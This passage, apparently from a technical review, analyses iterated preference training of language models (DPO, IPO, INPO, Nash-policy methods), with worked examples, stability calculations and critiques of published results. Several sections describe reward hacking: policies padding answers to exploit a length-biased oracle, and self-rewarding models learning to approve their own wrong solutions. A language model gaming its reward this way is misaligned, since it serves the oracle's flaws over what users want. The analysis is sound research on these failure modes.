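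### Simulations on HelpSteer ratings

To look beyond the symmetrical cycle, Chen and colleagues simulated the loop on their HelpSteer win probabilities. They ran IPO for 3,000 rounds on each of the 118 cyclic and 4,924 strongly transitive sets. Each policy was a list of four probabilities, not a trained language model, and they updated it exactly from the known win probabilities.

On the cyclic sets, the average size of the oscillation rose with α and with λ/β, as the theory predicts. It also varied widely between sets, so settings that left one cycle stable made another oscillate strongly. In the DPO version of the simulation, λ and β had far more effect than α. The strongly transitive sets had no preference cycle, and the same aggressive settings made the policy collapse onto the top response.

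One of the published examples doesn't fit the theory. Chen and colleagues describe a cyclic set that keeps oscillating at α = 0.9 and λ/β = 0.4, but with their published win probabilities, the growth factor at any fixed point is at most 0.91, so the oscillation should die out well within 100 rounds. Their other example, with α = 0.45 and λ/β = 8, does have a growth factor above 1 near the uniform policy.

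Further runs used estimates from five labels per pair instead of the exact win probabilities, and kept the same estimates throughout. Settling, collapse and circling all still occurred. But in the DPO runs with large updates, some strongly transitive preferences now produced temporary oscillations. Five labels can easily reverse a close comparison, so estimates that are never updated with new labels can be inconsistent even when the underlying preferences are consistent.

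### A Nash policy as the goal

If no response is best, training can instead aim for a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-response cycle, the Nash policy writes A, B and C equally often, because each response wins exactly half its comparisons against that mixture. A policy that always writes A loses two thirds of the time to one that always writes C.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, describe the search for such a policy as a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy and tries to win comparisons without moving far from π_0. The first player's score is

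J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_0) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_0)

and the second player tries to make it as small as possible. The game treats both players alike, so a policy scores 1/2 against itself. There is exactly one policy, π*, against which no opponent can score more than 1/2, and it satisfies

π*(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x) exp(P(a ≻ π* | x)/τ)

This is the solution of IPO when it samples from its own policy, so if an on-policy IPO loop settles, it settles on the Nash policy for τ = β(1 − α). That explains the earlier three-response example, in which the Condorcet winner first came second. The policy eventually reached probabilities of 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05, which are those of the Nash policy for τ = 0.1. The solution of on-policy DPO is not generally the Nash policy, although both are the even mixture in the symmetrical cycle.

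The usual measure of how far a policy π is from the goal is the duality gap, max J(π₁, π) − min J(π, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are its best opponents. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's score exceeds 1/2. Without a KL penalty, the policy that always writes A has a gap of 1/3.

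A Nash policy protects against being outvoted, but it does not necessarily serve everyone. If 70% of people always prefer A to B and these are the only responses, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always writes A, whatever the other 30% want. Nan and colleagues cite a proof that no smooth way of turning win probabilities into payoffs can guarantee that the Nash policy matches a chosen distribution of human preferences.

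### Methods that train against themselves

Several methods search for the Nash policy by comparing responses sampled from the current policy with each other, then moving the policy towards the responses that win most often. They differ mainly in how they estimate a response's average win probability and how they keep the policy from moving too far.

Nash-MD, from 2023, takes each step from a geometric mixture of the current policy and π_0, and also uses that mixture as the opponent. Sampling whole responses from such a mixture is infeasible, so in practice the opposing responses come from another policy that approximates it. SPPO uses the current policy itself as the opponent, and its game has no KL penalty towards a fixed policy. It estimates each response's win rate by comparing several responses with one another. Comparing all pairs among K responses takes on the order of K² queries. Rosset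 and colleagues' DNO belongs to the same family.

INPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, needs only one label per pair. In the notation used here, with β for the penalty on each step and τ for the final KL strength, it works as follows:

1. Start with π_0 as the current policy.
2. For each prompt, sample two responses independently from the current policy π_t.
3. Query the oracle and record the preferred response a⁺ and the other response a⁻.
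4. Obtain π_{t+1} by minimising the average over all pairs of

   ( log(π(a⁺|x)/π(a⁻|x)) − (τ/β) log(π_0(a⁺|x)/π_0(a⁻|x)) − (1 − τ/β) log(π_t(a⁺|x)/π_t(a⁻|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

5. Return to step 2 with π_{t+1}, and keep the last policy at the end.

Because both responses come from π_t, the random labels average out to the right target, and the exact solution of step 4 is

π_{t+1}(a|x) ∝ π_0(a|x)^(τ/β) π_t(a|x)^(1−τ/β) exp(P(a ≻ π_t | x)/β)

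INPO has the same formula as the IPO loop with λ = 1 and α = 1 − τ/β, so the same stability analysis applies. In the symmetrical cycle, INPO settles if β > τ/2 + a²/(6τ). For τ = 0.1 and a = 1/6, β must be above about 0.096.

The table shows the results of running INPO on the three annotators' cycle. INPO normally starts from π_0, but here π_0 is uniform and already the Nash policy, so the run starts from a lopsided policy to show how the probabilities move. Each cell gives the probabilities of A, B and C with unlimited labels, and τ is 0.1 for INPO. The first INPO column, with β = τ, is the same as on-policy IPO with a fixed reference.

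| Round | DPO, fixed reference, β = 0.1 | INPO, β = 0.1 | INPO, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.34, 0.00, 0.66 | 0.40, 0.12, 0.47 | 0.54, 0.21, 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.00, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.17, 0.34, 0.48 | 0.42, 0.21, 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.52, 0.23 | 0.33, 0.25, 0.42 |
| 4 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.32, 0.40 |
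| 5 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.37, 0.19, 0.44 | 0.29, 0.36, 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.21, 0.35, 0.44 | 0.31, 0.36, 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.24, 0.35, 0.41 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |

DPO falls into the three-round rotation by round four. INPO with β = 0.1 also rotates but slowly approaches the even mixture, with its deviation shrinking by about 4% per round near the centre. Doubling β halves the step, but the deviation then shrinks by about 31% per round, and the policy is within a percentage point of the even mixture by round ten. The smaller step converges faster because less of the movement is around the mixture rather than toward it.

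### The average policy and the last one

From round four onwards, each response's probability in the DPO column averages one third over every three rounds. This average is close to the Nash policy, although no single policy in the column is. In games of this kind, the average often converges even when the individual policies don't, and many guarantees apply only to the average.

For INPO, Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy over T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds. Few engineers would want to serve a chatbot with the average policy, because that means keeping the model from every round and picking one at random for each response.

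They also prove a result for the last policy. If β grows in proportion to the round number, the KL divergence from π* to the policy after T rounds is at most

32C²/(τ²(T + 1))

where C is at least 1 and depends on how far the policies can move from π_0. This guarantee needs τ to be positive. Without a fixed anchor, INPO corresponds to α = 1, and in the cycle its last policy spirals outwards at every constant β. With β = 0.2 the deviation grows by 11% a round, and with β = 1 by 0.5%.

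The cycle settles slowly when the anchor is weak. At τ = 0.01, it settles only if β is above 0.47. Even with the best constant β, reducing a small deviation tenfold takes about 430 rounds, compared with about six at τ = 0.1. The general guarantee is looser, and at τ = 0.1 it ensures a KL divergence below 0.1 only after about 32,000 rounds. Zhang and colleagues trained their language models for three rounds. Their theory establishes where the loop would end up, but a three-round run may stop far from that point.

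### Results with language models

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model with two oracles: a Bradley–Terry reward model, which cannot produce a cycle, and a preference model, which can. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval 2.0 rates are length-controlled.

| Training method | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
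| None (starting model) | – | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterated DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterated DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

Zhang and colleagues take the higher scores with the preference model as evidence for dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption. But the two oracles were trained separately and may differ in accuracy, and Dong and colleagues had already found that the preference model was better at judging reasoning. A cleaner test would fit a reward model to the preference model's own labels and use that reward model as the second oracle, so that only the structure of the preferences changed.

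INPO's lead over iterated DPO is also hard to attribute to cycles. On AlpacaEval 2.0, INPO led by 14.1 points with the preference model as the oracle and by 9.3 points with the reward model, whose labels contained no cycles. Most of the advantage must therefore come from something else, such as the squared loss with its finite target or the moving reference.

The algorithm samples two independent responses, but in the experiments Zhang and colleagues sampled eight and used a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons to find the best and worst. This method assumes that a best response exists. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle. If A and B are compared first and the winner is then compared with C, C will probably win. The response that enters last has the advantage, so the label depends on the order of comparisons.

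Removing the anchor by setting τ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 42.6 to 41.6 with the preference model and from 37.6 to 35.4 with the reward model. In the three-response cycle, the same change makes convergence impossible. The small drops in score over three rounds show no sign of cycling, but three rounds are only long enough for one turn of the fastest cycle in the table.

### Responses that the loop never finds

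A method with the right target can still fail to reach it because it never samples the responses that matter. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β, where β is the final KL strength (written τ above).

Their example has three responses. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A and C tie. The starting policy, π_0, writes A and C with probability e^(−1/(4τ)) each and B the rest of the time. INPO samples its pairs from the current policy, so at first it compares B only with itself. Such pairs have no effect on the loss, so π_0 remains a valid solution and the policy can stay there until it samples A or C. At τ = 0.02, each has a probability of about 1 in 270,000. After 33,000 pairs, there is at least an even chance that the loop has learned nothing.

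The policy stuck on B is poor. A policy that always writes A would beat it in almost every comparison, and would still score about 0.75 after the KL penalty of 1/4.

These preferences contain no strict cycle, since the order A, B, C is consistent with all of them. The failure comes from rare responses, as it does for iterated DPO with a true reward. Nan and colleagues also make the starting policy worse as τ falls, so the theorem does not mean that lowering τ on a given model always multiplies the labels it needs. If a good response already has a probability of 1%, the loop soon finds it at any τ.

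Lee and colleagues give a more favourable result for general preferences. Their learner fits a preference model and plays the Nash policy for the latest estimate. They prove that this policy's duality gap is proportional to the squared estimation error, and that the total shortfall grows only with the square of log T. The result holds for many penalties besides KL but assumes that the available responses cover the features well. According to Nan and colleagues, the bound still has a factor exponential in 1/τ when the penalty is KL.

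ENPO, Nan and colleagues' own method, removes that factor by training an exploratory second policy to find responses on which the current policy could still be badly wrong given the comparisons so far. Another term in the loss raises the probability of the current policy's own recent responses, which keeps each update close to the previous policy. The guarantee requires the number of queries in round t to grow as t³, reaching about a million in round 100.

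For language models they use DENPO, an approximation that needs less computation and replaces the search for the explorer with a simple surrogate. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and repeated every run three times. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and the standard deviation across runs. The starting model scored 28.6%.

| Step penalty β | INPO | DENPO |
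|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 44.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.00375 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 45.5 ± 0.9 |
| 0.0019 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.1 |
| 0.0009 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

With small steps, INPO and DENPO perform about equally. As the penalty weakens and the steps grow, INPO falls below the starting model while DENPO improves slightly. The oracle was a reward model, which rules out cycles in the labels, so a cycle can't explain INPO's decline, even though the instability cycles cause also appears at small β. Large steps can evidently damage a model for other reasons, and the experiment supports DENPO as a way of tolerating them. With each method at its best setting, DENPO scores 2.1 points higher, which is not much larger than the variation between runs.

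### How common cycles are

In the HelpSteer data, 1.6% of the sets of four responses contain a cycle. If coin flips had decided all six comparisons in each set, about 62.5% of the sets would have contained one.

The 1.6% depends as much on the construction as on the people who gave the ratings. Choosing a rating category at random for each pair helps to create cycles. In a population where people care about different categories, every comparison would instead average over all of them. Ties make strict cycles less common, because whole-number ratings are often equal, a tie gives a win probability of exactly 1/2, and one tie is enough to break a strict cycle. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

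Direct comparisons provide little evidence of cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 1954 and 1969 in which people made intransitive choices, but those did not involve long written answers. In most counts, judging models give no more cyclic verdicts than random labels would produce. The best evidence is still from Chawla and colleagues, who found inconsistencies too large to be noise, but they studied short, fixed items.

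Counting cycles also does not fully measure the risk, because stability depends on their depth relative to β. At β = 0.1, on-policy DPO circles when the win probabilities exceed 54.3%, and detecting a cycle that shallow would take hundreds of repeated labels per pair. Such cycles may be common among responses of nearly equal quality. They do little damage by the oracle's standard, because no opponent can beat the policy more than 54.3% of the time. However, the policy still loses its variety, and which response it ends up writing depends on when training stops.

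### Whether Bradley–Terry is good enough

The reasons for keeping Bradley–Terry are mostly practical. Strict cycles appear to be uncommon, reward models take less compute to query than preference models, and switching to a preference model improved iterated DPO by only 0.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. INPO's results also suggest that the Nash methods keep much of their benefit with an ordinary reward model.

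A fixed reward model prevents circling, because its scores don't change as the policy moves. In the three annotators' cycle it gives A, B and C equal rewards, so the policy stays at π_0, which is the Nash policy when π_0 is uniform. If π_0 instead writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best opponent always writes C and wins 55% of the time, so ignoring the cycle does only modest harm. The loop can circle again if engineers refit the reward model in each round using only new responses from the current policy, because the fitted rewards then depend on the sampler in exactly the way DPO's implicit rewards do.

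The better argument against Bradley–Terry applies even without cycles. Preferences can have a clear winner even when no reward fits them, as in the earlier example of a Condorcet winner that came second. Which response a fitted reward ranks first can then depend on the sampler. A fixed reward model keeps such an error for the whole run. An on-policy loop with a general preference oracle can correct it if the steps are small enough for the loop to converge and the policy still generates the responses that need to be compared.

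## When the oracle is wrong: errors that grow over rounds

When the training loop converges, it does so towards the oracle's preferences, which can differ from what people want because the reward model is biased, some labels are mistakes, or the oracle averages the preferences of people who want different things. New comparisons from the same oracle do not correct its bias. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the oracle's score keeps rising while quality by the intended standard stalls or falls.

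### A small bonus for length

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses:

- a short one of 100 words, with an intended reward of 0
- a complete one of 200 words, with an intended reward of 1
- a padded one of 400 words, with an intended reward of 0.7

The oracle adds 0.25 for every 100 words, so its rewards are 0.25, 1.5 and 1.7. People would prefer the padded response to the complete one 43% of the time, but the oracle prefers it 55% of the time. The bonus narrowly reverses this ranking and leaves the others unchanged.

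The table follows iterated DPO with β = 0.5, unlimited drawn labels and the previous policy as the reference.

| Round | Short, complete, padded | Average words | Oracle's reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 170 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.07, 0.68, 0.25 | 244 | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.01, 0.64, 0.36 | 271 | 1.56 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.00, 0.55, 0.45 | 291 | 1.59 | 0.86 |
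| 5 | 0.00, 0.35, 0.65 | 330 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.00, 0.07, 0.93 | 386 | 1.69 | 0.72 |

The first rounds mostly remove short responses, which the oracle and people both dislike. The remaining choice is between the padded response, which the oracle prefers, and the complete one, which people prefer. Each round multiplies the odds of the padded response over the complete one by about 1.5, and from round three onwards the intended reward falls while the oracle's reward keeps rising.

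With a fixed reference, the policy would stay at its round-one values, with an intended reward of 0.85, which is slightly below the peak but well above the final reward with a moving reference. Always marking the likelier winner would push the policy towards padding even faster.

### Longer responses in practice

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, studied this problem in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They first trained it for one round on other models' responses, then repeated the training with its own. The same reward model ranked the responses in both runs. Using the model's own responses raised the average length from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 8.8 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 2.9.

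Further rounds improved performance and made the responses even longer. Shen and colleagues partly attribute the growth in length to the similarity between responses from the same model. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, pairs written by the model averaged 0.86, compared with 0.64 for pairs in the older dataset. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a slight preference for length can determine the label, as position bias can. But the iterated runs also included more training steps, so the repeated rounds may not explain all of the growth.

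Their remedy multiplies the reference's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a constant c greater than 1. With drawn labels, the exact solution becomes

π ∝ π_ref^c exp(r/β)

Long responses usually have lower total probability because they contain more tokens, so raising the reference to a power above 1 favours shorter ones. It also favours responses that are already likely under the reference. This effect compounds when the reference is updated each round. At c = 1.1, an initial difference in log-probability grows 2.6-fold over ten rounds, even without the reward. The full method, AIPO, also includes a term that maintains the probability of preferred responses. It performed about as well as SimPO with much shorter responses, even though SimPO divides log-probabilities by length.

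A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for each word or character. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) samples two responses from the latest policy, labels them with a reward model and applies the length penalty during training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, apply the penalty earlier, when they choose the best and worst of 16 responses. Without it, their preferred responses averaged 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They searched for the penalty that brought this difference close to zero. The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter model after one round, with AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates in per cent.

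| Length penalty | Average characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| Enough to balance lengths | 2,109 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| Twice as much | 876 | 9.1 | 14.4 |

Balancing the lengths worked well here, but it assumes that better answers aren't longer than worse ones. In the three-response example, the preferred response in pairs from the starting policy would be about 26 words longer on average even if people supplied every label. A penalty that removed this difference would also remove some of people's preference for complete answers. A length penalty also doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for confident wording.

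### Label errors carried forward by the reference

Random oracle errors have no consistent direction, but their effects persist when the reference policy is updated each round. If chance errors in round one make a bad response more likely, round two uses the resulting policy as its reference, and the KL penalty then discourages changes that would correct the mistake.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds. They used each round's policy as the next round's reference and flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. The table shows the win rate against the starting model, judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The last column shows the third-round result for their own method, which forms the reference by merging the weights of all policies so far.

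| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With 70% of labels flipped, the oracle is wrong more often than right, and each round moves the policy further in the wrong direction. At 50%, the labels carry no information and the policy hardly changes. Only the 10% and 30% runs really test the effect of accumulated noise, because most of their labels are still correct and exact training would continue to improve the policy. Both runs declined in round three by about two points on a test of 1,000 prompts. Each decline could be due to chance, but the 10% run also fell on a separate length-controlled measure, from 28.7 to 23.4.

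Accumulated training error fits the decline better than over-optimisation, the explanation Fu and Xue give. Over-optimisation would have raised the score from the reward model that had supplied the labels, but that score also fell, from 0.621 to 0.589.

Merging helped by 5.7 points at a flip rate of 30% and by 6.9 points when no labels were flipped, so its benefit can't come only from cancelling label noise. A merged reference keeps the policy closer to its earlier versions, which may help whatever the source of the error.

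### Reward models trained on the policy's own responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy against a separate reward model, which many engineers refit to labels on each new policy's responses. Refitting should correct the reward model's errors, but Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that it can also perpetuate them.

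For example, suppose a response's true value is 2L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. The value peaks at 1 when the response is 100 words long and falls to 0 at 200 words. The reward model can only represent a reward proportional to length, wL, and engineers refit w each round to match the true value at the policy's current length. This gives w = 2 − L.

At 100 words, the reward model correctly predicts a value of 1, but its slope is 1, so it predicts a higher value for longer responses and the policy lengthens them. At 150 words, the true value is 0.75. Refitting lowers the slope to 0.5, which is still positive, so the policy lengthens its responses again. It stops only at 200 words, where the true value is 0. The reward model was accurate for the policy's own responses in every round, but its slope led the policy to produce worse ones.

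Gauthier and colleagues describe the general case as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Write θ for the policy's parameters, φ*(θ) for the reward model's parameters after refitting, and J for the policy's penalised reward. The total effect of changing θ is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

Standard training uses only the first term and treats the reward model as fixed. The second term measures how the policy's responses change the next reward model. In the example, a policy trained with both terms maximises wL after refitting, which equals the true value, so it stops at 100 words. Omitting the second term causes a failure that has been called alignment collapse.

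Computing the second term exactly is infeasible for large models, so foresighted policy optimisation (FPO) approximates it with a correction for each response. One version uses the oracle to find where the reward model is overconfident. The other compares the two latest reward models. If refitting has just lowered a response's reward, this version lowers it further, on the assumption that it is still too high.

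They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 rounds, with another language model in place of human annotators. In each round, they fine-tuned the policy on the best of eight responses instead of using DPO. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, the version that consults the oracle beat standard training 440 times and lost 256 times. Some of its advantage may come from selecting responses using oracle judgements that standard training did not have. The version without these judgements won 242 times and lost 201 times, with 374 ties.

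These results show that the correction can help, but comparing final models doesn't establish that the standard run collapsed. The clearest collapses occurred in small simulations, where they were most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true value. A more flexible reward model substantially improved standard training. In the length example, a reward model with a curved term would find the peak if it were trained on data from several lengths.

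The theory also assumes that labels reflect the true value. If annotators themselves favour padding, accounting for the next reward model only helps the policy satisfy that bias.

### Models that label their own responses

In self-rewarding training, the policy acts as its own preference oracle. This saves the expense of collecting labels and training a reward model, but new rounds add no outside information about what people want.

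Chen, Liu and colleagues label responses with the implicit reward from the previous round, β log(π_t/π_{t−1}), and use π_t as the next reference. If the labels were drawn from the corresponding win probabilities and training were exact, the solution would satisfy

log(π_{t+1}/π_t) = log(π_t/π_{t−1})

up to a constant. Each round would therefore repeat the previous step. After K steps, the policy would be the same as if engineers had trained once on the original labels, which came from GPT-4, with β/K. Any error in the first estimate of the reward would grow along with the rest.

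The method raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7% for one model, and from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6% for the other. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. The first model did best when the original GPT-4-labelled comparisons made up half of its training data, which suggests that the self-generated labels needed an outside check.

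Their implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that implicit rewards generalise worse. But these pairs came from the first round, when the policy was close to the one that defined the implicit reward, so they do not show how accurate the labels would be after several rounds.

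Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simpler form in which a response's reward is its own log-probability. With the previous policy as the reference, an exact round gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Three responses that start at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 move to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after one round; 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 after two; and 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00 after three. The response that was most likely at the start ends up with nearly all the probability, whether or not it is correct.

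Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But they define failure as the model giving its most likely response a probability of at most 1/2, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as a success. The theorem explains why self-rewarding makes a model consistent, but consistency improves accuracy only on questions where the most likely answer is already right. If the three probabilities belong to answers to a mathematics problem, three rounds raise the accuracy from 50% to 98% when the first answer is correct, and lower it from 30% to 2% when the second is.

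*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and rewarded a model when its answer matched the majority of its own answers. After an initial improvement, the reward jumped while accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. A model can get a perfect score by giving the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on correct answers, but performance then deteriorated in almost every setting. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

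A small number of outside labels may be enough to prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model answered questions about the quality of its own solutions and eventually learned to write wrong solutions that it approved. Supplying the correct answer during evaluation for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, stabilised training. These runs used reinforcement learning and problems with definite answers, so the same share may not be enough for iterated DPO on open-ended prompts.

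In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether personality traits grow when DPO always favours the newest model. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained it for several rounds with its latest responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. The trait often grew to an extreme, but it mostly did not grow when they restarted each round from the original weights.

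Restarting also reset the reference to the original model, but the trait would still grow with or without the reset if each round trained to the exact solution. Let u_t be log(π_t/π_0). With a moving reference, u_{t+1} = (1 + 1/β)u_t. With a reset, u_{t+1} = u_t/β, which is still a tenfold increase at β = 0.1. The restarted runs probably stayed stable because each round stopped long before the exact solution. This fits the one exception Roe and colleagues found, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, though even there the trait stopped growing after the second round. Restarting therefore limits how much training can accumulate, but it doesn't correct the labels.

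### What averaging over people loses

An oracle can match the average preference accurately and still represent what people want poorly. Suppose 60% of people each prefer response a to b with probability 0.9, and the other 40% each prefer b with probability 0.99. The average win probability for a is 0.544, so a is preferred on average.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group's reward gap is 2.2 in favour of a, and the second group's is 4.6 in favour of b. If their rewards are on the same scale, the average reward is higher for b. The labels don't reflect this because each person contributes only one vote per comparison, so a preference of 0.99 counts for little more than one of 0.9, although its reward gap is about twice as large.

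Repeated rounds make the loss worse. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and β = 0.1, it produces b 15% of the time after one round of DPO with sampled labels. With a moving reference, the share falls to 0.5% after three rounds. The people who strongly prefer b almost never get it, and more labels from the same population would make this result more certain.

If engineers record who supplied each label, they have alternatives to averaging. They can fit a separate oracle for each group, include a user's stated preferences in the prompt, or give extra weight to a group that would otherwise do badly. Like averaging, which gives every vote equal weight, these methods require a decision about whose preferences count, but they make that decision explicit.

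### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only under a condition?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO can go wrong even when the oracle's labels follow a true reward. They claim that it optimises the same objective as RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy π* gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. If Δr is the difference in reward, this requires

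log(π_ref(a⁺|x)/π_ref(a⁻|x)) > −Δr/β

The condition fails when the reference favours the worse response too strongly. According to the paper, RLHF then still trades off reward against distance from the reference, while DPO optimises a different objective and can get stuck on policies that prefer the worse response.

The claim that RLHF and DPO are equivalent only under the condition is false, as an example with two responses shows. Suppose a has a reward 1 higher than b, the reference policy produces a 10% of the time, and β = 1. The log-ratio is −2.2, which is below −1, so the condition fails. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of a by e, which gives a a probability of 23%. For DPO, the oracle prefers a with probability σ(1), or 73%, and the expected loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is 1. That also multiplies the odds by e, so the two methods have the same solution even though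 the condition fails.

The derivation of DPO relates reward gaps to changes from the reference, and doesn't require the preferred response to end up more likely. DPO always pushes the gap wider if the same response in a pair is labelled the winner every time, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues treat it as though it does so whatever the labels. This difference from RLHF comes from the label rule, and it also arises when their condition holds.

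The argument that the policy gets stuck has a similar problem. The weight on a pair's gradient depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, so it starts at 1/2 however strongly the reference favours the worse response. In the example, it has fallen only to 0.1 when the two responses become equally likely. The updates shrink, but the policy can still cross that point if the labels keep favouring a.

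In the example, the expected DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58 while the policy still writes the worse response 77% of the time. RLHF has the same limitation. An engineer who needs the better response to be more likely has to improve the reference, lower β or change the objective. Repeated rounds with a moving reference also work here, raising the probability of the better response, a, to 45% and then 69%. If the oracle wrongly favoured a, the same rounds would make the worse response more likely.

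The paper's alternative, CPO, adds a margin that requires a larger gap. It scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, against 28.9% for DPO, with 90% intervals of roughly two points either way. This result suggests the margin may be useful, but it doesn't support the theorem, because a lower β also requires a larger shift in probability.

### Several oracles and pessimism

Errors that differ between reward models are easier to catch than shared ones. Suppose three reward models score the complete response 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the padded one 0.6, 0.7 and 1.7. The averages are equal, but the lowest scores are 0.9 and 0.6. Taking the lowest score removes the effect of the one model that greatly overrates padding. But if all three models learned from annotators who liked long answers, they would share that bias, and the lowest score would still reflect it. Gauthier and colleagues cite research from 2024 which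 found that groups of reward models reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's mistakes.

Pessimism applies the same caution to a single reward model by subtracting an estimate of its uncertainty. In the length example, the oracle scores the padded response 0.2 above the complete one. If only a few comparisons support this difference and its uncertainty is 0.45, the pessimistic difference is −0.25 and training does not favour padding. After several hundred comparisons, the uncertainty might fall to 0.05, and the pessimistic difference of 0.15 would favour padding. Pessimism therefore protects against errors on responses the oracle has rarely judged, but not against a consistent bias in the oracle.

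This penalty is the opposite of the bonus that exploring methods give uncertain responses. The two can work together if the bonus helps decide which responses people label and the penalty helps decide which ones the policy learns to write.

Only a judgement from outside the oracle can reveal a consistent bias. About 100 human comparisons between complete and padded responses would measure the win probability with a standard error of about five percentage points, enough to suggest that people prefer the padded response less often (43%) than the oracle does (55%). A sample this small is more useful for estimating the bias and correcting the oracle than as extra training data, because human labels would have to make up about 40% of the comparisons between these two responses before the combined labels stopped favouring padding.

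### Errors that new rounds correct

Iteration can also remove errors that a fixed dataset would preserve. Suppose people label accurately, but the original dataset compares only the short and complete responses. A reward model that estimates a gain of 1 from the extra 100 words may extrapolate and predict a reward of 3 for the padded response, whose true reward is 0.7. At β = 0.5, the policy trained on this estimate pads 92% of its responses.

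More training on the fixed dataset would never reveal the mistake, but human comparisons of pairs from the new policy can. About 12% of those pairs contain one complete and one padded response. Once the reward model learns from these that padding is worse, training against the fixed reference reduces the padded share to 11%. This works because the error came from missing data and the new policy produced the missing responses. It also requires a reward model that can represent a peak, unlike the one in the collapse example.

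Some of the experiments fit this pattern. With no flipped labels, Fu and Xue's ordinary iterated DPO improved in every round. Chen, Liu and colleagues also ran a second round of DPO on the original GPT-4-labelled comparisons, without new responses. One model's length-controlled win rate fell from 13.4% to 5.0%, well below its starting level. Two rounds on a mixture of those comparisons and new self-labelled responses raised it to 20.7%. The second model's win rate rose slightly on the original comparisons, from 20.2% to 21.0%, so repeated training on old comparisons is not always harmful.

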